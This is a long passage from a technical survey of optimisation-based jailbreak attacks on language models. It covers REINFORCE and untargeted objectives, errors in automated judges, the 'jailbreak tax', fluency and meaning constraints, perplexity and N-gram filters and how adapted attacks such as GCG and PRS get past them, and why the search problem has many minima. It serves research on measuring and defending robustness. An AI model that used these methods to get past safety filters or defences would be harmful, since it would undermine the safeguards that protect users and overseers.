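| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The success rate rose in every case. Each step took longer because the model had to generate replies and the search had to evaluate longer texts. Steps took about 9 times as long on average for the substitution attack in one set of runs, and 33 times as long for projected gradient descent. For the same running time, the REINFORCE versions still mostly did better.

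Most of the new objective's benefit seems to come from using it to choose between candidates. On Llama 3 8B, making random substitutions and choosing the best candidate with the new objective clearly outperformed the standard attack, which uses gradients to propose substitutions and the token-forcing loss to choose among them. This fits Xiao's finding that the standard attack discards good candidates.

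The largest relative gain was against circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to break down into incoherent text when it starts to produce harmful content. Against a version of Llama 3 8B with this defence, the substitution attack succeeded on 2% of requests with a fixed target and 23% with REINFORCE. The widely quoted 50% comes from an easier test, which included only requests where the attack had already succeeded against the undefended model and gave the search those successful replies to start from.

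Part of the gain may come from a better target rather than the estimator. When Geisler and colleagues used token forcing with targets tailored to Llama 3, its success rate on the undefended model rose from 35% to 70%, close to the 73% that REINFORCE reached with the ordinary target. But against the defended model, token forcing with tailored targets reached only 14%, compared with 48% for REINFORCE with the same targets. Separating the effects of the target and the loss requires controlled comparisons, which a later section describes.

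### An untargeted objective

Huang and colleagues also drop the fixed target and maximise the judge's score J(L(p)), where L(p) is the model's reply to the prompt p. They split the problem into two differentiable parts instead of estimating the gradient from samples. First, they start from the model's refusal and follow the judge's gradient to find a reply r* that scores as highly as possible. Then they search for a prompt that makes the model's output match r*, using the squared difference between two sets of logits as the loss. In effect, the method is token forcing with a target that the search computes and keeps updating.

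Huang and colleagues prove that solving the two parts solves the original problem, but the proof treats prompts and replies as continuous variables. It also assumes that the first part considers only replies the model can produce, which by definition have a matching prompt. In practice, the method only encourages this by keeping r* similar in meaning to the original reply. With real tokens, the best-scoring reply may be one that no feasible prompt produces.

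The results depend heavily on the judge. The search optimised the score of one judge, GPTFuzzer, and Huang and colleagues then scored the replies with both GPTFuzzer and HarmBench's judge. Averaged over their six models and two sets of requests, with 100 search steps for each attack, the untargeted method succeeded 71% of the time under GPTFuzzer's scoring, compared with 45% for the best earlier method. Under HarmBench's scoring, the untargeted method succeeded 63% of the time. That beat the other gradient attacks but equalled PAP, which rephrases requests without using gradients and had succeeded 21% of the time under GPTFuzzer's scoring.

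### Judge error

A search that maximises a judge's score will also find the judge's mistakes. In Geisler and colleagues' projected-gradient experiments on Gemma 1.1 2B, the judge that guided the search classified 96% of attacks as successful, while a second judge classified 70% as successful using replies of the same length. Their substitution attack used the same judge for the search and the final test, so those results were not checked against a second judge.

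*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. Only 1,437 of those labels, or 22%, rated the reply as harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance at telling harmful replies from harmless ones in a balanced sample. On replies from a REINFORCE attack on Llama 3.1 8B, one judge had an AUROC of 0.48. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the ordinary substitution attack, the figure was 0.64.

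Judges can still be useful on ordinary replies despite these numbers, since the study labelled only flagged replies and so left out the plain refusals that every judge gets right. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, and the best one agreed with people on 92% and 95% of them. But accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when harmful replies are rare. Only 73 of the 330 replies in the second set were harmful, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right 78% of the time. One of the six reached 85.5% accuracy, although more than a third of the replies it flagged were harmless.

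A judge with few false alarms can still mislead a search when real jailbreaks are rare, because most of the replies it flags may be harmless. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its judge against human labels on replies from recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If 10 of 1,000 replies are truly harmful, a judge with these error rates will flag about 8 of them along with 23 harmless ones. If an attack draws 100 replies, all harmless, and the errors are independent, the judge has a 90% chance of flagging at least one. An attack that stops at the first flagged reply would count this as a success.

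One correction uses the judge's precision p, the share of flagged replies that people confirm as harmful. If an attack has produced K flagged replies to a request, the chance that at least one is really harmful is 1 − (1 − p)^K, assuming independent errors. With p = 0.5, one flagged reply gives a 50% chance and three give 87.5%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that such corrections can change the ranking of attacks. On one small model, the attack with the highest uncorrected success rate had the lowest corrected one. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) applied the correction to an attack it had optimised against a judge. The success rate fell, but the attack was still clearly better than the method it was built on, which shows that optimising against an imperfect judge can produce real gains as well as false ones.

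Judges also make more mistakes on some models than on others. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), HarmBench's judge had a false-positive rate of 43% on text from a model with circuit breakers, compared with 1% to 6% for ordinary models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Geisler and colleagues used this judge for their result against circuit breakers and note that the defended model's replies often degenerate into stuttering. The rise from 2% to 23%, or to 50% on the easier test, may therefore overstate how much harmful content the attack obtained.

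A defence can also exploit judge error. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) describes training a model to respond to successful attacks with replies that look harmful to automated judges but contain less usable guidance. Six outside AI safety researchers rated the replies and confirmed the difference. Against such a model, a search can reach a nearly perfect score without getting what the attacker wanted.

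### The jailbreak tax

A reply that complies with a harmful request may still be useless to an attacker. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* record willingness to comply, so an answer counts as harmful even if its instructions would not work. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a judge meant to measure how useful a reply would be to an attacker. But judging whether dangerous instructions are correct takes expertise that most human raters, and possibly most judges, do not have.

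In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by using questions with known answers. They instructed or further trained models to refuse multiple-choice biology questions or school mathematics, then applied eight jailbreaks. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing refusal training and reworded harmless sums to sound dangerous, counting bombs instead of ordinary objects. As a control, they also reworded the sums with unicorns and other harmless oddities to check whether strange wording alone confused the model.

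They define the tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (accuracy before refusal training − accuracy of jailbroken replies) / accuracy before refusal training

Refusals do not count towards the accuracy of jailbroken replies, so the tax is separate from the success rate. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly before it learns to refuse them, and 60% of its jailbroken answers are correct, the tax is (90 − 60)/90, or one third.

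The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its accuracy on school mathematics, falling from about 94% to about 8%. The largest losses came from attacks in which a second language model rewrites the prompt. Countermanding the instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, so the model still had the ability, and the jailbreak caused the loss. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and its tax. This is to be expected, since neither the token-forcing loss nor a judge of compliance contains a term for correct answers, and a search does nothing to preserve them.

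Larger Llama models did not have a lower jailbreak tax, but newer models do. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks, most of them about biology. The average loss of accuracy was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned at length. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best, as a determined user would. Accuracy fell more on questions that require reasoning than on questions of recall. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needs the most reasoning and 12% on the one that needs the least. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on a large loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe.

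## Which prompts are allowed: fluency and meaning as constraints

A search can only return prompts from its feasible set, whatever the loss, and researchers disagree about what that set should contain. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, treat this set as the threat model, which states what an attacker may do. One of their tasks is to make an image generator draw a dog. The prompt "dog" solves this immediately, so they excluded words such as "puppy" and "labrador" to make the task worth studying.

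In jailbreak research, the feasible set combines up to three limits:

T = {x : |x| ≤ n, PPL(x) ≤ τ, d(x, r) ≤ δ}

Here x is the whole prompt and r is the original request. The first constraint caps the number of tokens, the second caps the prompt's perplexity, and the third caps its distance in meaning from the request. Length is easy to check, but fluency and meaning each need a computable proxy.

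### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] )

The bracket contains the log-probability of the text, and dividing by n makes long and short texts comparable. If three tokens have probabilities ½, ¼ and ⅛, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If the third probability drops to 1/8,000, the perplexity rises to 40.

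Because perplexity is averaged over tokens, a prompt can have low perplexity overall even if it contains a short run of nonsense. Suppose 90 tokens of a 100-token prompt have a probability of 1/10 each, and a run of ten has a probability of 1/10,000 each. The whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 20, but the run by itself has a perplexity of 10,000. Some filters therefore also check the perplexity of short windows within the prompt.

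A limit on perplexity cannot replace a constraint on meaning, because perplexity does not track meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three examples, scored with GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237, and "This film is goodd" 1,045. The typo keeps the meaning but raises perplexity far more than changing "good" to "bad", which reverses the meaning.

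### What "the same meaning" must preserve

Attacks on text classifiers usually reword a clean text, such as a film review, without changing its meaning. Maus and colleagues point out that this constraint does not apply to prompts, which have no clean version to reword.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) defines a jailbreak as a transformed version of an original request, "with the same intent", that the model answers. Under this definition, the wording can change, but a full answer must still give the user the same thing. For the toy model that avoids tea, the original request might be "How do I brew tea?" A prompt asking how to steep the leaves of *Camellia sinensis* in hot water has the same intent, though it shares few words with that request. "How do I brew coffee?" changes only one word but has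 a different intent.

Embedding similarity is one way to approximate how close two texts are in meaning. A model converts each text into a vector, and the searcher computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) uses a related score, BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens. Such scores are fast enough to compute at every step, but they measure how alike two texts are overall. So the tea and coffee questions would probably score as close, and a long prompt that contains the original request might score as distant from it.

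The alternative is to check meaning through the reply. Boreiko and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if the reply was both harmful and relevant to the original request, and two of them labelled 2,000 replies on both criteria. A prompt that drifts from the request tends to fail this test because its reply is irrelevant. However, the check requires a full reply, and automated judges make errors. The most accurate judge the team tried agreed with the human labels 92% of the time and missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks.

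A search that only adds a suffix to the request largely avoids drift in meaning, but the suffix may be unreadable. According to *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), attacks that rewrite a request to make it readable tend to dilute its intent, while attacks that keep the intent and ignore readability produce text that filters can detect.

### A limit or a penalty

A searcher can impose fluency in two ways. Let F(x) be a fluency cost, such as the logarithm of the perplexity. The constraint form sets a limit c:

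minimise L(x) subject to F(x) ≤ c

The penalty form adds the cost to the loss with a weight w:

minimise L(x) + w F(x)

The two forms can give different answers. Suppose a search has three candidates:

| Prompt | Loss | Fluency cost | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 8.5 | 11 | 16 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the cost may not exceed 5, A is not allowed and B is the best choice, since its loss is lower than C's. But B never has the lowest total at any weight w, because A's total is lower than B's whenever w is below 1.2 and C's is lower than B's whenever w is above 0.8.

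On a graph of loss against cost, the straight line from A to C passes through a loss of 5 at a cost of 5. B has a loss of 6 at the same cost, so it lies above the line, and minimising a weighted sum never selects it. If B's loss were 4, any weight between 0.8 and 1.2 would select it. Prompts have no halfway points, but in a convex problem the point halfway between A and C would be available and would have a loss and a cost of at most 5 each, so B would not be the best choice under the limit.

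*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a continuous example of the same failure. The problem is to minimise cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below ε. With ε = ½, the solution is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. But for any weight w, the penalised sum cos x + w sin x has its minimum at one of the two ends. At π/2, sin x is 1, which breaks the limit. At 0, the limit holds, but cos x is 1, which is higher than at π/6. In convex problems, the right weight generally does recover the constrained solution.

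Even where a suitable weight exists, it is hard to guess, because the weight alone does not show what level of fluency will result. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicated, it took seven training runs to set half of a neural network's parameters to zero with a penalty. A limit specifies the level directly. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) explains that a searcher can vary the limit to trace the whole trade-off curve, including the parts that no weight selects.

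The argument about B assumes that the search finds the global minimum of the penalised loss. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026), a paper on the design of structures, notes that a weighted sum can still reach points like B if the search only finds local minima. Prompt searches usually find only local minima. With w = 1, a search could by luck stop at B because no single substitution improves the total.

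According to *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), jailbreak researchers nevertheless typically allow every prompt and penalise high perplexity in the objective. COLD-Attack (2024), described in a later section, also adds fluency to its objective as a weighted term. A penalty is reasonable if the tester only prefers readable prompts, but a limit exactly represents a filter, which either accepts or rejects a prompt.

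### Fluent prompts with no fluent path between them

A fluency limit can also split the feasible set into separate pieces. Without one, a search can turn any prompt into any other of the same length by changing one token at a time. With one, every prompt along the way has to be fluent too. Suppose a prompt contains the phrase "in French", a better one has "auf Deutsch" (German for "in German") in its place, and each word is one token. There are two direct routes:

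- in French → auf French → auf Deutsch
- in French → in Deutsch → auf Deutsch

Both routes pass through a mixture of languages. If the first and last prompts have perplexities of 30 and 60, the mixtures have 400 or more, and the limit is 100, the search can take neither route. There may be a detour through other fluent phrases, but those would change the request and could have a higher loss. If there is no detour, the feasible set is disconnected. In either case, "in French" can be a local minimum even though a better prompt is only two substitutions away.

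A penalty allows the mixed phrases but raises their loss, so a search that tolerates temporary rises in the loss can pass through them. A limit describes a filter more accurately, but it makes the search harder.

Changing several tokens at once also helps. To turn modern English into Shakespeare's style, Forristal and colleagues had a language model rewrite the whole sentence at each step. Changing "How are you?" to "How art thou?" one token at a time would require passing through "How art you?", which their scoring method would probably reject. In a test where they could draw exact samples for comparison, ten rewrites came closer to the correct average score than 130 single-token changes. Some of the gain may have come from the rewriting model, which was much larger than the one that proposed single tokens and could change the sentence's length.

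*Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis--Hastings* (2021) reports a similar effect from changing blocks of tokens. The share of steps that led to new text rose from about 12% to 41% in translation and from about 9% to 20% in free generation. Neither study involved jailbreaks, but both samplers faced the same obstacle, since they tended to reject the broken text between two good sentences.

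### Perplexity filters and the attacks that followed

Fluency became a constraint because defences could detect unreadable prompts. The suffixes that Zou and colleagues' search produced in 2023 were mostly unreadable. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that rejects any prompt above a perplexity threshold, which they set at the highest perplexity found in a standard collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter caught every attack on four models and 99% of those on a fifth. A version that checked windows of ten tokens caught them all. The two versions also rejected about 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, respectively, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a filter used by itself.

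Jain and colleagues then let the attacker adapt by adding a perplexity penalty to the loss. As the penalty's weight rose, the attack's success rate quickly fell below that of the same harmful requests with no suffix. The drop could have meant that fluent jailbreaks were rare or that the search was too weak to find them. The researchers left open whether better optimisers would succeed.

In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that editing a string of fixed length rarely produces readable text, because changing an early word can change the meaning of everything after it. The number of fluent continuations also varies by position. Many words can follow "I like", but after "San Franc" almost the only option is "isco". They generated the prompt from left to right, weighing fluency against the attack's objective at each token. The resulting prompts had lower perplexity than typical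 user prompts and still worked as jailbreaks.

In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) reported success rates above 93% on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B, with perplexities below 33. When they simply penalised perplexity, some of the resulting prompts scored as fluent but were nonsense to a human reader. Perplexity is a proxy for readability, as the token-forcing loss is for harm, and a search can lower either one without making the prompt readable or the output harmful.

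More recent results confirm that fluent jailbreaks are not rare. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* uses a language model as a prior over prompts, and its attacks had perplexities similar to those of ordinary user prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity detector over 3,000 records of fluent attacks. The detector flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. The paper attributes this to using the detector against the wrong kind of attack, since it does work against unreadable suffixes.

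Adjusting the threshold cannot solve this problem, because harmless prompts can also have high perplexity. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) gives technical documents, multilingual text and specialist jargon as examples. A threshold low enough to catch fluent attacks would reject many of these. Researchers still use the 2023 filter as a baseline. For example, *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) computes perplexity with GPT-2 and sets the threshold at the highest perplexity among the original requests.

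### The N-gram threat model

These studies measured perplexity with different models and thresholds, so their results are hard to compare. Boreiko and colleagues proposed a single fluency limit, based on counting pairs of tokens, for all attacks and target models.

An N-gram model estimates the probability of a token from the N − 1 tokens before it, using counts from a large body of text. Boreiko and colleagues use N = 2, so only the previous token matters:

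P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

They add 1 to every pair's count so that unseen pairs do not have a probability of zero. The perplexity of a window of W tokens is

PPL₂ = ( 1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w_W | w_{W−1}) )^(1/(W−1))

For example, if "hot" follows "drink" 5% of the time and "tea" follows "hot" 20% of the time, the window "drink hot tea" has a perplexity of √(20 × 5) = 10.

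The counts come from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and computer code. A prompt is feasible if every window of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of natural text meets. This is lenient, since even a model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary used for the counts, Llama 2's, would have a perplexity of 32,000. Even so, the limit excluded all 95 unreadable suffixes in a test set. Longer N-grams worked less well because natural text also contains many longer sequences that never occur in the counts, so the threshold has to be higher.

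A table of counts defines the same feasible set of prompts for every target model, whereas a limit based on the target's own perplexity would allow different prompts for different targets. Consulting the table also takes little computation, and a researcher can see exactly which pairs make a prompt unusual. For instance, successful attacks on Llama 2 7B by an adapted version of GCG, Zou and colleagues' substitution search, used an unusually large share of pairs typical of Reddit. The threat model also fixes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and records the computation each attack uses.

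Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. They adapted each attack to discard candidates that break the limit. The table gives average success rates.

| Attack | What the search changes | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | a suffix inside a handwritten template, at random | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | a suffix, guided by gradients | 28% | 24% |
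| AutoDAN (a different method with the same name) | text before the request | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | the wording of the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | a suffix, one token after another | 10% | 10% |

The filter reduced the success of unadapted PRS and GCG almost to zero, which makes the defence look much stronger than it is. Once adapted, both attacks still outperformed the three designed to produce fluent text. PRS's lead does not show that its search is better, because Ben-Tov and Sharif later found on Gemma 3 12B that attacks using its template succeeded mainly because of the template, not the optimisation.

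A tighter limit has more effect but also rejects more natural text. With a threshold that lets through 95% of natural text windows, PRS struggled to exceed 25% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 63% at the original threshold.

The filter's standard for natural text is also based mostly on English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests, the filter rejected 69% of them in Finnish, 52% in Polish and 38% in French, compared with 0.3% in English and none in Chinese or Korean. They describe the rates as relatively low for most languages with simple word structure, but a service with French or Finnish users could hardly accept rejecting so many requests.

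### Whether to limit fluency at all

Jain and colleagues, who tested the early filters, argued against constraining the prompt because nobody checks what a user types into a chatbot, so an attacker gains little by hiding the attack. They proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead, measured in model evaluations. At the time, a search over text took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier.

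Boreiko and colleagues reply that attacks already have to pass perplexity filters, so fluency is a constraint in practice. They also credit the agreed limits on image attacks with much of that field's progress, although they acknowledge that this agreement held back research on other kinds of limit.

The two groups also differ on whether making the search take more computation counts as protection. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, PRS succeeded 62% of the time under both the N-gram limit and a limit based on the model's own perplexity, but the search under the perplexity limit used about 4.5 times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues say this extra computation gives a false sense of security, since the jailbreaks still exist. Jain and colleagues think a defence is worth having if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs. A factor of 4.5 would not deter a determined attacker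 for long, and the added expense falls as computation gets cheaper.

Whether to limit fluency depends on what the test is for. To measure a model's own robustness, a tester should not limit fluency, because a limit can only remove prompts and may hide failures. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* reports that some prompts with high perplexity still succeeded, as long as the reply was fluent. To test a complete system with a perplexity filter, the tester should use that filter's threshold as a hard limit. However, *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) found that low-perplexity suffixes had an advantage against perplexity filters but not against defences that judge meaning.

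A jailbreak search can drop the fluency constraint, because a malicious user does not need to write fluently. But it still needs a constraint on meaning, with some check that the reply answers the original request.

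## Why the problem is non-convex and has many minima

A fluency limit can trap a search by ruling out every path between two good prompts. The loss can also trap it, even when every prompt is allowed, as an example with nine prompts shows.

### A toy problem with three local minima

Suppose a prompt has two free positions and the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c. The table gives the loss of each prompt.

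| First token | Second token a | Second token b | Second token c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| b | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| c | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

The global minimum is bb, with a loss of 0.2. If a search starts at aa and changes one token at a time, its first move can only be to ab, ba, ac or ca, which have losses of 2.0 or 2.5. A greedy search accepts only improvements, so it stays at aa, where the loss is five times as high as at bb. The prompts bb and cc are also local minima, because changing either token raises the loss. The other six prompts are not, because changing one token can make the two match, which lowers the loss.

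Where a greedy search ends depends on its starting prompt and its rule for choosing moves. If it compares all four neighbours and moves to the best one, it ends at bb from five of the nine possible starts, at cc from three, and at aa only if it starts there. A search that optimises one position at a time, beginning with the second, does worse, ending at aa from all three prompts that begin with a. From ac, for example, it changes the second token to a, which is the best token after a, and then keeps the first token because a is also the best token before a.

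These searches get stuck because the effect of changing one token depends on the other. Changing the first token from a to b raises the loss by 1.0 if the second token is a, but lowers it by 1.8 if the second token is b.

### Convexity and token mixtures

The table has no points between prompts, so the convexity inequality does not apply to it directly. To test for convexity, we need a relaxation, which replaces the choice of one token by a weighted mixture of tokens. One simple relaxation treats the weights as probabilities. Let pᵢ be the weight of token i at the first position and qⱼ the weight of token j at the second. If we draw the two tokens independently, the expected loss is

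F(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ L(i, j)

Halfway from aa to bb, both positions are half a and half b, so the prompts aa, ab, ba and bb each have probability ¼. The expected loss is (1.0 + 2.0 + 2.0 + 0.2)/4 = 1.30. A convex function's value at the midpoint cannot exceed the average of its values at the two ends, which is 0.60 here, so the expected loss is not convex. If t is the weight of b at both positions, the loss along the line is 1 + 2t − 2.8t². It rises from 1.0 to about 1.36 before falling to 0.2, so gradient descent starting at aa would stay there too.

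The coefficient −2.8 is L(aa) + L(bb) − L(ab) − L(ba), which measures how strongly the two positions interact. On the line from ab to ba, the coefficient has the opposite sign. Unless the interaction is zero, the loss bulges upwards along one of these two lines. The expected loss is therefore convex only if no positions interact.

A non-convex relaxation can have just one minimum. Suppose that the prompt aa has a loss of 0, ab and ba have 1, and bb has 1.5. Halfway from aa to bb, the expected loss is 0.875, which is higher than 0.75, the average of the losses of aa and bb, so the relaxation is not convex. Yet a greedy search reaches the global minimum, aa, from every starting prompt.

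Convexity also depends on the relaxation. Instead of drawing the two tokens independently, we could pair them in whatever way gives the lowest expected loss for the chosen weights. Halfway from aa to bb, we would always pair a with a and b with b, which gives an expected loss of 0.60. This relaxation is convex for any table, and its lowest value is the loss of the best prompt. But it doesn't make the search easier, because finding the best pairing means comparing all possible prompts.

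The claim that "aa" is a local minimum concerns the discrete problem, where each move is a single substitution, while the claim that the loss is non-convex concerns one particular relaxation. In practice, attackers usually feed the model a mixture of embeddings instead of using either of the two relaxations above, because computing the expected loss would require a separate run for every prompt.

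### Where the minima come from in a real model

Words in a prompt often depend on each other, as the tokens in the toy table do. If a searcher wants a model to recommend tea with milk, "always add milk" and "never omit milk" are both good prompts. Changing only the adverb or only the verb in either one gives "never add milk" or "always omit milk", which ask for the opposite. Each good prompt can therefore be a local minimum of the discrete problem.

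This example also illustrates a second cause of non-convexity, which is that many wordings have the same effect. If a convex function takes its lowest value at two points, it must take the same value everywhere between them. That relaxation is therefore not convex if a mixture halfway between two equally good wordings is worse than either. Each additional paraphrase or language that conveys the request to the model can add another minimum. But equivalent wordings also give the searcher more prompts that would work.

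Many different replies can also satisfy the goal. Suppose one reply has loss (x − 1)², where x is a single adjustable number, and another has loss (x + 1)². Each loss is convex, but a searcher who accepts either reply can use the lower of the two, which is zero at both 1 and −1 and rises to 1 halfway between them. Token forcing removes this cause of non-convexity by fixing one opening, but the interactions and the equivalent wordings remain. An objective that averages a judge's scores over all replies brings back the cause that token forcing removes.

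The non-linearity of the network underlies all this. If the loss were a linear function of the one-hot vectors, each token would add a fixed amount whatever its neighbours were, and every local minimum would be global. A transformer's attention layers instead multiply numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from another. Even a plain product is non-convex, since xy equals −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) but 0 halfway between them. The non-linearity also affects soft prompts, so a search over free vectors can have several minima even though it never has to choose a token.

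### Prompts that look different and work alike

These arguments show how several minima can arise, but not how common they are in real models. Experiments give good evidence that very different prompts can produce similar replies. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took ordinary requests such as "Describe the star formation process." and sampled 100 replies to each from Vicuna 7B. For each request, they then used Zou and colleagues' substitution search, GCG, to find another prompt that made those replies as probable as possible. Many of the resulting prompts look like garbled scraps of several languages but draw much the same replies as the originals, so the team called them evil twins.

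To measure how closely a prompt p imitates an original p*, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

d(p*, p) = E[log P(y | p*) − log P(y | p)], with y drawn from P(y | p*)

The divergence is zero only if both prompts give every reply the same probability. For the request about stars, the garbled twin had a divergence of 4.4, which means that a typical reply is about 80 times less probable after the twin than after the original. Over a 50-token reply, that is a drop of about 8% per token, so the twin is a close but inexact imitation. Some other searches failed to find a close twin. For the same request about stars, GPT-4, which had seen only the replies, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3.

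Twins found on one model can also work on others. When Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins found on Vicuna to Google's Gemini Pro, GPT-4 rated 75 of the replies as faithful answers to the original request. The lowest figure among 14 models was 36, for Claude 3 Haiku.

Good prompts also seem to be spread widely through the search space. In one test, the search did about as well after the team removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens from the vocabulary, mostly to get rid of strange characters. The smaller vocabulary can form only roughly three in every million of the original 20-token prompts.

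On about 90% of the requests, a search that started from GPT-4's suggestion found a closer imitation than one that started from arbitrary tokens. In a convex problem, the starting point affects only how long the search takes. Several minima would explain the difference, but so would searches that ran out of steps before finishing.

To test whether a garbled twin is just a few relevant words plus padding that has no effect, the team replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a special token that stands for an unknown word. This generally changed the replies more for the twins than for the natural prompts. In Vicuna and two other model families, nearly all of the twins' tokens had some effect.

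If nearly every token matters, most substitutions should disturb a twin, as we would expect near a local minimum with steep sides. But the test doesn't show that the twins are local minima. It used only one replacement per position and compared the altered twin with the unaltered twin rather than with the original request, so a replacement that made the twin a better imitation would also have counted as a change. Showing that a twin is a local minimum would require testing every possible replacement at every position. A search that samples a few hundred candidates per step can easily stop improving at a prompt that is not a local minimum.

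The results for word order varied more between models. Shuffling the tokens affected the twins less than the natural prompts in the Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma models, somewhat more in Mistral, and about equally in Vicuna. Where order matters little, one good prompt gives many similar ones, since ten different tokens can be arranged in 3.6 million ways.

### Many short searches against one long one

If greedy searches get stuck, trying several random starts should help. In the toy problem, a search that always moves to the best neighbour reaches bb from a random start with probability 5/9 (56%). With three independent starts, the chance that at least one reaches bb is 91%.

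In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, BOSS, on Llama 2 7B. BOSS divides a fixed number of updates among several short runs, continues the most promising ones and then picks the best suffix. The runs all start from the same suffix and differ only in which candidates they sample. With the total number of updates unchanged, several runs produced suffixes with a higher average success rate on seven other models than those from one long run. This was true for all three of the attacks they built on. More runs did not always help, and the team suggests that too many leave too few updates for continuing the good ones.

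BOSS's gains come at least partly from its rule for selecting suffixes, not just from searching more broadly. GCG selects suffixes by their average loss, whereas BOSS gives extra weight to the training requests with the highest losses. On Llama 2, the full method raised GCG's success rate from 43.7% to 78.7%. Xiao and colleagues got 55.0% when they used the new rule only to decide which runs to continue, and 65.2% when they used it only for the final choice. The comparison does not include a broad search that uses the average loss for both choices, so it cannot separate the effect of breadth from that of the new rule.

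The experiment that varied only the number of runs is better evidence, but local minima are not the only possible explanation. A long run can waste updates without being stuck. In the search on Llama 3 8B described earlier, for example, the token-forcing loss kept falling after the success rate had levelled off. Xiao and colleagues also did not check whether their runs ended at local minima. Their result does suggest that chance choices early in a search affect how good the final suffix is, since the runs had the same start and the same loss. The reported uncertainties should also be read with caution, because the paper's own caption describes the standard deviations for a second source model as placeholders.

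### Does a larger model have more minima?

Non-convexity is sometimes given as the reason larger models are harder to attack. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on three open models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Parameters | Success on general harmful requests | Success on coding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 62.6% | 66.1% |
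| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 4.0% | 12.3% |

Tan and colleagues write that larger models are "likely" more robust because their losses are more complex and highly non-convex, but they did not measure this. The three models come from different developers and were trained differently, so size is only one of many differences. On coding requests, the two smaller models' results are within the margin of error of each other, although one model is twice the size of the other.

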